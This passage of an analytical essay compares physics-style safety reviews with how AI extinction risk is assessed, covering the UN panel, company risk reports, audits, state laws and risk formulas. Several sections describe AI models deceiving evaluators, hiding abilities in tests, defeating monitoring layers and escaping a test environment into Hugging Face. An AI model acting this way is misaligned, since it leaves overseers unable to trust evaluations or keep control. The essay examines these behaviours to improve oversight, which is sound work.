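Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel "fully independent" at the press conference for its preliminary report (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The UN's press release described the members as independent of any government, company or institution. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's inclusion of Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

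Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. This protects against orders from an employer, but it doesn't remove a member's stake in how the public sees that employer. The report lists the members' countries but not their employers or financial interests.

The panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund, for funding, without saying how much each gave. On 25 September Byline Times, a British newspaper, published an investigation into the panel's links with donors who had also financed companies the panel assesses. The UN has since acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026).

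Most of CERN's 2008 assessment group drew a salary from the laboratory under review. A shared donor is a weaker tie than that, but the acknowledgement still casts doubt on the description "fully independent". The panel is more independent than any of the collider reviews in another respect, because its members include specialists in ethics and policy as well as people who build AI.

### The International AI Safety Report

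Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety. The first edition, published in January 2025, found that experts disagreed about the risk of extinction (Milmo, 2025, *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*).

Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues published the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. They concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities that could lead to people losing control of them, but were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without help. They also reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

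That is the closest any of these bodies has come to addressing the extinction claim. The report describes the range of opinion without judging which side has the better argument. Its finding about existing systems is ten months old. The UN panel relies on the same report for several of its main points, including the argument that waiting for better evidence may leave governments too little time to act. The two assessments are therefore less independent than their separate mandates suggest.

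### Company risk reports and their outside reviewers

AI companies hold most of the evidence. They can test models before release, read internal records and see how their own researchers use AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the companies under evaluation design most of the safety tests, and that government experts mainly get the results the companies choose to share.

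Some companies publish arguments about safety as well as test results. In October 2025, Anthropic released a *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report put the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. Of the documents here, these two are most like a collider review, because one group set out a safety argument and another looked for flaws in it. But the argument covered only one model, which Anthropic had already released.

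Governments also test models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated computer network. OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute judged that its result supported the rating. It tested the models with their safeguards turned off, which ordinary users cannot do. The test measured one dangerous ability and was not meant to estimate the chance of extinction.

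A company can delay its own models. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Within weeks, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

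OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee is part of its board and oversees safety across the company. A reader commenting on Christiano's statement quoted OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, which lets the committee halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Another reader objected that most of the danger comes from training a model and using it internally. Christiano's account supports this objection, because the automated research he fears would happen inside the company before any release.

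Christiano now sits on that committee, so he is reviewing a danger he helped to publicise, much as Frank Wilczek did at Brookhaven. He has no shares in OpenAI. He still advises the US government, but in that role he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any evaluations of models. He wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Audits under the new rules could supply some of that evidence.

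### Auditors and whistleblowers

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported this month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards are set.

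Illinois has gone further with a binding law, SB 315. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Coxon and Christiano both described dangers that might arrive before 2028. Such audits usually check whether a company follows its own safety rules, not whether those rules are good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

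California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Extinction would qualify, but a company could assess much smaller disasters in detail and hardly discuss extinction.

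SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. The whistleblower protection would have done little for Coxon, who posted a general warning on social media and did not accuse Anthropic of any violation. It is more useful to an employee who has found, for example, that a company hid a dangerous test result.

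### What each body can see and stop

In the table, "not settled" means that the rules or contracts still have to determine the answer.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | Evidence it can see | Does it publish? | Can it delay anything? | What it has assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | UN General Assembly | Three governments and a private fund | Existing research | Yes | No | AI risks in general; no verdict on extinction |
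| International AI Safety Report | Governments choose the chair and advisers | Mainly the UK government | Existing research | Yes | No | The range of expert opinion; no verdict |
| Company safety teams | The company | The company | Internal data and unreleased models | In part | Yes, if managers agree | Particular models |
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI Foundation | Internal data | Not routinely | Yes, releases | OpenAI's models and practices |
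| METR | Companies invite it | Donors | What companies share | Usually | No | Particular models |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | UK taxpayers | Models that companies provide | Often | No | Particular models and abilities |
| White House Accord auditors | The companies | Presumably the companies | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Nothing yet |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Presumably the companies | Presumably the companies | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Nothing yet |
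| California officials under SB 53 | The state | The state | Company summaries, incident reports and whistleblowers' reports | Yearly summaries from 2027 | No | No verdict on extinction |

None of the groups in the table is responsible for deciding whether the extinction claim is sound. The two international groups could take up the question, but they work from existing research and cannot demand a company's internal data. The groups that see unreleased models assess them one at a time. Only the companies and OpenAI's committee clearly have the power to delay a model, and both are part of the organisations under review.

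Reviews of individual models do not settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Hubinger can consistently believe that every current model is low-risk and that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, because the predicted danger comes from later systems that today's models help to build. A company could pass every review until those systems are built. Collider reviewers faced a milder version of this problem. Brookhaven's committee was right about RHIC, but its assurance that later machines could not make black holes lasted only about two years.

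The public has no official assessment to consult on whether Hubinger's 10% is far too high, or too low. This gap does not show that the claim is true. The UN panel plans its first full report for 2027 and can issue shorter briefs before then. The topics it has named for those briefs include child safety, the environment and AI in space, but not loss of control.

Some of the lawmakers behind the new rules do not think the rules are enough. The lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI wrote in a letter of 4 September 2026 that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably "the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe" (New York State Assembly, 2026). They addressed their request for these efforts to the companies.

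## Applying the physics practices to AI claims

Collider reviewers could count natural collisions, but there is no natural record of machines more capable than people. The short record of AI is a poor substitute. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that anyone who extrapolated from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably find a very low chance of extinction. That estimate would apply to current technology, but the warnings are about systems that nobody has built yet.

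Physicists also had well-tested theories. They could not work out whether strange matter was stable, but they agreed on how to calculate the energy of a cosmic-ray collision. No comparable theory predicts what goals an AI system will acquire in training. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about both the scenarios for an AI catastrophe and the numbers that go into them, and that they have few methods for assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

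The probabilities people do offer are far higher than those given for colliders. Hubinger's 10% is five million times the main bound on the risk from RHIC. Experts also disagree far more widely about AI than they did about RHIC. No strangelet theorist thought that RHIC would probably destroy the Earth. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the views of two AI pioneers. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate makes loss of control the default result of building superintelligence, while Yann LeCun considers the chance negligible.

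RHIC's start date gave its reviewers a deadline, but AI companies release new models every few months, after using them internally. Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI* argues that the technology is less like nuclear weapons than like telephones and vaccines, which developed gradually. Gradual development gives AI reviewers one advantage over collider reviewers, who had no small disasters against which to test a risk estimate. AI systems already fail in minor ways, so their reviewers can run this test, which Ord and colleagues recommended.

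Brookhaven could have waited to run RHIC, because no other laboratory was about to run a similar machine. AI developers, by contrast, have rivals. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes how distrust has increased the number of competing developers. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI was founded partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led to Anthropic and xAI. A verdict against one company's model would leave the others free to continue.

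### Which practices carry over

Evidence from nature, which physicists used to judge collider risks, doesn't help with AI claims. The nearest substitute is experiments on weaker AI systems, but reviewers would have to decide whether those systems are similar enough to the ones they fear, just as RHIC's reviewers had to decide whether collisions of iron nuclei were similar enough to collisions of gold. An AI system, unlike a gold nucleus, might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Häggström therefore calls testing largely circular, because reviewers can trust the results only if they already know that the system isn't deceiving them. His objection gets stronger as systems get better at deception.

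Worst-case assumptions have to be adapted for AI. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react. AI reviewers can similarly assume that a model is trying to cause a disaster and ask whether it could succeed, so they don't need to know its goals. But they need an upper limit on what the model can do, and a test gives only a lower limit, because people may later find ways to make the same model do more. Häggström notes that people tend to keep discovering new abilities in leading models for many months after release. The method fails for a future superintelligence, because assuming hostile goals and unlimited ability amounts to assuming the catastrophe. Ord and colleagues also warned that choosing the most pessimistic inputs does not help if the reviewers' model of the situation is wrong, which applies to both physics and AI.

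Layered safety arguments can carry over from physics to AI if reviewers check that the layers are separate. A developer might argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, would not try to, would be caught by monitoring if it did try, and could then be switched off. A model that was good at deception could defeat the first three layers at once. Engineers look for such weaknesses with a fault tree, a diagram that joins possible failures with AND and OR gates and shows the smallest combinations that would cause a disaster. If the tree shows that undetected deception would be enough by itself, the developer has fewer separate layers than it thought.

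A set of layers also protects only against the disasters its designers had in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the risk into two parts:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Here E is a permanent existential outcome, such as extinction or humanity losing power for good, and C is a particular catastrophe caused by AI. The second term includes cases where people gradually and permanently lose power without any such catastrophe. A reviewer who leaves that term out assumes it is zero, and should say so.

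A second panel would be worth having only if it could examine the models. CERN's policy committee read two documents and endorsed them. An AI panel that only read documents would learn little, because so much depends on which tests the company chose to run. The second panel should design its own tests and include people known to disagree with the first panel, who are much easier to find in AI than they were in collider physics.

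Of the physics practices, Calogero's opposing teams apply best to AI claims. AI companies already employ "red teams", but these usually try to make a model misbehave, whereas one of Calogero's teams would attack the argument that the model is safe. Reviews of AI also need a team to attack the argument that it is dangerous. Ord and colleagues warned that people who want a particular answer, whether protesters or advocates, tend to build risk models that produce it.

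Setting a risk threshold beforehand is the practice that needs the most work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI development. Häggström reports that Aaronson put his own at 2%, because he hoped AI would save humanity from other dangers. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, whereas Kent guessed that most people would accept about ten expected deaths from a collider.

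Häggström's main objection is to applying such a limit to one model at a time. If each release has probability p of ending in permanent loss of control, and the releases are independent, then after n releases

chance of still having control = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each release carries an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one falls below one half at the 35th release. The risks may not be independent, because they might all depend on a single unknown fact about how training shapes goals, and the total risk would then be lower. But a limit on each model's risk still doesn't determine the total, so the threshold should cover all developers' releases over a whole period.

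*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests borrowing the British safety principle that operators must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This avoids multiplying a tiny probability by an almost unlimited loss. But on its own, the principle would permit a 5% risk that nobody could practicably reduce. Rules for AI would need both a duty to keep reducing the risk and a fixed ceiling on it, as in the British radiation rule that Kent cited.

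Whoever sets the threshold should also not be free to dismiss the people who apply it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that the cyber abilities of one of its models had reached "critical", the top danger level in its framework. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had dismantled the team responsible for such judgements, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI.

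AI companies could also publish successive versions of their safety arguments. Kent and Wagner found flaws in Brookhaven's report because they could read it, and publication would let outsiders check the companies' arguments in the same way. The companies would have to withhold details that would help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, but the second panel could check those details in private.

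Renewed approval after a revision is more important for AI than it was for RHIC. At RHIC the safety argument changed but the machine stayed much the same, whereas an AI system can itself change, through further training or access to new tools, without any update to its safety argument. Approval should therefore lapse when the system or the argument changes substantially, or when users discover an ability that the original tests missed.

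### How doubt changes low and high figures

Ord and colleagues' formula combines a report's own probability estimate with the chance that its argument is mistaken. It applies to reports that warn of danger as well as to those that reassure. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose a company's safety report puts the risk of catastrophe from a model at 1 in 10,000. A reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument fails, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it does:

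0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900

Now suppose someone argues that the risk is 10%. The reviewer gives that argument an even chance of being sound and again puts the risk at 1% if it isn't:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055, or 5.5%

Allowing for doubt about the argument makes the low figure about eleven times higher and cuts the high one almost in half. In both cases, the result moves towards the reviewer's fallback, which is the risk the reviewer would assume if the argument were worthless. The table shows the results for different inputs.

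| Claimed risk | Chance the argument is sound | Risk if it fails | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1% | About 1 in 900 |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 1% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 15% |

A company gains almost nothing by reducing its claimed risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, because the possibility of error already accounts for most of the total. It would do better to make the argument more reliable. Doubting an alarm lowers the estimated risk less than sceptics might expect. Someone who thinks it 90% likely that the alarm is unsound still faces a risk of 1.9%, or about 150 million expected deaths. Doubt can also raise the estimate, since a reviewer who would put the risk at 20% if the alarm were unsound ends up more worried than the person who raised it.

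The fallback is the weakest input. For the LHC, physicists could argue that even if one calculation was wrong, a disaster would still need several unlikely things to be true. There is no agreed equivalent of that argument for AI. If the fallback for the company's report is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, the overall risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100, and publishing that range would be a good start. Lohn (*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, 2026) points out that policymakers do not have to ask experts for a single probability when there is so little evidence, and recommends other tools for expressing uncertainty.

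The formula can also count the same doubt twice. Hubinger and Christiano gave overall beliefs, which may already allow for the chance that they are wrong. A reviewer should apply the discount to an argument with stated steps, such as Carlsmith's. For an overall belief, the reviewer should either skip the discount or ask what went into the belief.

### Reviewing an outsider's argument

A philosopher who has never worked for an AI company might publish an argument, citing only public research, that training gives AI systems unintended goals and that a sufficiently capable system with such goals will kill everyone. A government might then ask a panel to review her claim.

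The claim passes triage. It has a mechanism, companies could postpone the work, and the stakes easily justify a few months of the panel's time. It does not contradict any tested theory, but that counts for little because there is hardly any theory to contradict. The panel then asks the philosopher to state exactly what she is predicting and by when, because an argument that humans will lose control of AI does not by itself show that they will go extinct.

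Next the reviewers break the argument into steps. Häggström's version has three: people can build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to seize control of the world, they can do so fairly soon, and the machine may put its goals ahead of human welfare unless people align those goals. Published measurements of how long a task AI can complete are relevant to the timing, and laboratory tests in which models disobeyed their developers are relevant to the goals. The step from a system with bad goals to the death of everyone has the least evidence and deserves the most attention. Critics often object that a system without robots can only produce text. Häggström replies that it could use the internet or persuade people to act for it. A red team could turn that reply into a detailed sequence of events, and a blue team could look for the point where people would notice and intervene.

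The philosopher has no access to unreleased models, so the panel has to arrange the decisive tests. Before the tests are run, she and the companies each write down which results would count against their own claims. If a company refuses to cooperate, the panel reports the refusal and marks that step as untested. It should not treat the refusal as proof of danger, because the company may be protecting trade secrets.

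She has no job at the company to lose, but she may depend on AI companies for research access or grants, so the panel should request the tests in its own name. She may also earn royalties from a book on the subject or take donations from people who share her fears. She should declare this income, and the panel should give less weight to her personal estimates because of it, but not to steps that other people can check.

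An adequate answer would go through the steps of her argument and identify any that fail, with the evidence. If nobody knows whether a step holds, the panel should say so and give a range. It should also reply to each substantial objection, which CERN's reviewers failed to do with Plaga's. The panel might conclude that the argument fails for current models but remains open for more capable ones. It would then name the abilities that would reopen the review. Saying that companies take safety seriously, or that AI has killed few people so far, would not answer her argument.

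### Reviewing an insider's confidential evidence

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company tells a regulator that a new model hid some of its abilities during internal tests. Managers left the result out of the safety report. The engineer thinks the omission could lead to a catastrophe, but the test logs are confidential.

The panel begins by separating what the engineer saw from what he infers. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) applied this distinction to Coxon. He rejected the prediction that humanity might be gone within five years, but thought Coxon was well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking. The imaginary engineer is a good witness to the test result and the omission, but he is one expert among many on whether a catastrophe would follow.

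The reviewers need the original logs and the model itself, since a summary from the company could repeat the omission. The company should give them both directly, under legal compulsion if necessary, so that the engineer doesn't have to smuggle documents out and risk being accused of theft. The reviewers then rerun the test and interview the engineer's colleagues one at a time. None of the existing bodies that assess AI clearly has the power to do all this.

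The company could retaliate by dismissing the engineer, who may also have shares that he would forfeit by leaving. The regulator could keep his name secret, require the company to preserve his pay and shares during the review, and make it justify any later dismissal. Public attacks are harder to prevent. According to Marcus, after Coxon resigned, people spread false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Confirming the test result quickly is probably the best protection, because the case then no longer depends on the engineer's character.

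The engineer's shares give him a reason to keep quiet, which makes his report somewhat more credible. If he also holds shares in a rival, he has a reason to exaggerate. His managers' interests matter just as much. In a thesis on the LHC controversy, Arvidsson (2023) recommended examining the people and organisations behind a risk assessment as well as the information they relied on. The panel should therefore find out who removed the test result, why, and whether their pay depended on releasing the model on time.

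Suppose the reviewers confirm everything. In the illustrative safety report above, the claimed risk was 1 in 10,000, with a 10% chance that the argument was wrong. If the hidden result raises that chance to 50%, the overall risk rises from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 200. That increase would be a good reason to withdraw approval and delay the model, but it would not show that AI is going to kill everyone, because the engineer's evidence concerns only one step toward that outcome.

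The panel has to convince people who will never see the logs. It could publish its verdict, its reasoning and a description of what it withheld, and let a second panel with the same access check the withheld material. Fully secret reviews would be much harder to trust. In *History is always for someone and for some purpose*, an online discussion of the Los Alamos and Brookhaven reports, one reader objected that the public would have to rely on scientists whose projects got funding only if they found the risks acceptable.

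### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

In 2025 Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had worked with Bostrom on observer selection, called on AI companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of superintelligence. He named this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quoted him as saying "They have to calculate the percentage" and reported that his own calculation had come to 90%.

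The 90% figure depends on strong assumptions. Tegmark and his students (Engels and colleagues) had AI models play simplified games in which one model tried to oversee another, then estimated how often a weaker system could successfully oversee a much stronger one. At one assumed gap in ability, they estimated that oversight would fail about half the time in the most favourable game and about nine times in ten in the least favourable. The researchers had instructed the models to misbehave, and they acknowledge that real oversight would be more complicated. The 90% figure therefore fairly describes some of the games, but it is not a measured risk from superintelligence.

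Tegmark supports demanding a number because regulators already do so in other industries. American nuclear reactors, for example, have to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance partly because they have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI companies have no such records for superintelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of existential risk from AI present speculation as measurement.

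The history of Compton's own estimate of three in a million is a reason for caution about probability estimates. Nobody has traced it to a calculation, and sources disagree on the number. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give 3 in 100,000, while PC Gamer gives one in three million. LA-602 gave no probability, but it was useful because other physicists could check its energy balance. Tegmark is right that companies should have to do more than say they feel confident. It would be better to require a safety argument that states its assumptions, and to treat any resulting percentage as provisional.

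### Häggström's comparison with 1945

Häggström compares the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 with the first atomic bomb test. LA-602 ended with a call for further work. OpenAI's technical report judged that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". He argues that in both cases the people in charge went ahead without knowing that it was safe to do so.

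The comparison contains a mistake, because LA-602 dates from more than a year after the test. The similar closing sentences are also weak evidence, since scientists end many reports by asking for more research. Nobody could have put out a burning atmosphere, whereas a company can usually withdraw a model it runs on its own computers.

His broader argument does not need the comparison. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and he believes that none has done so. One objection is that nobody could show this without a settled theory, so the rule would ban harmless models too. The German constitutional court's approach to the LHC suggests a reply, because the court required stronger assurance as the possible harm increased. Developers of a weak model could meet the burden by showing that it lacks dangerous abilities. The burden would become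 hard to meet only for systems capable enough to make catastrophe a serious concern.

Häggström also asks for public consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue. He accepts that giving every individual a veto would stop technological progress. Such elections would give the public a say that it never had over the bomb or the colliders, though a national election would still exclude most of the people at risk.

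### Mueller's false alarms

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller places the September warnings in a long series of alarms. After the First World War, prominent people predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau declared that nothing could prevent a nuclear war. Later alarms concerned Japan, China and terrorism. Mueller adds that today's alarmists have protected themselves, because if humanity is still here in ten years, anyone who gave a 10% chance of extinction can claim to have been 90% right.

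ITIF, an American technology think tank, had used the LHC in a similar way. Its *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) likened fears of "God-like AI" to fears of the collider and complained that experts had "indulged the fantasy". One of its examples was the 2001 paper by Giddings and Thomas, though they expected any black holes the collider produced to evaporate at once.

A record of false alarms is a reason to be cautious about believing the next one, but it puts only a weak upper limit on the share of alarms that are true. By the rule used for the office worker and her lift, it would take about 30 false alarms in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten is true. Mueller lists fewer than ten, and several of them concern the same feared war. Observer selection weakens the record further, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of extinction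 to the list. The alarms also had different causes. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts just as much emphasis on how many predicted disasters never came, but accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and must be evaluated separately. Physicists eventually answered the fear about the LHC with a detailed argument based on white dwarfs, but there is no similar answer yet to the fear about AI.

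Mueller also agrees with a New York Times editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If so, some past disasters may have been averted partly because people took the warnings seriously, in which case those warnings were not simply false. Mueller is right that survival cannot refute a 10% forecast. Reviewers can instead ask forecasters what smaller events they expect over the next year or two, then check whether those events happen.

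### Ball's unreliable insiders

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but objects that journalists treated them as authorities. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, Coxon pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and got into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball thinks anyone who followed the news could have told that story. He also complains that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at 10%. The article's standfirst goes further and calls people in the industry less reliable commentators than others. In a later Prospect essay, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball offers a possible reason, arguing that AI companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men building things beyond ordinary understanding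 and now believe it themselves.

This is a good reason to discount an insider's opinion about extinction but not an insider's evidence, since employees may be the only people who know that a model behaved badly in an unpublished test. Ball's suspicion also applies equally to insiders who offer reassurance, as he partly recognises when he criticises Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for forecasting an end to all disease. If neither kind of insider is reliable, the case for outside reviewers with access to the models is stronger. People outside the companies, including Yudkowsky and Häggström, had made the same claim at length before Coxon did.

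Ball argues that journalists covering the Hugging Face incident should have blamed OpenAI instead of describing a machine that had "gone rogue". Citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, he notes that the company had turned off the usual safeguards, that its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet, and that they could have shut the model down at any time if they had been paying attention. His criticism of the coverage is fair, but a safety argument that depends on engineers closing every route and watching closely has to include the chance that they won't, just as the designers of Castle Bravo should have allowed for the possibility that they had missed a reaction.
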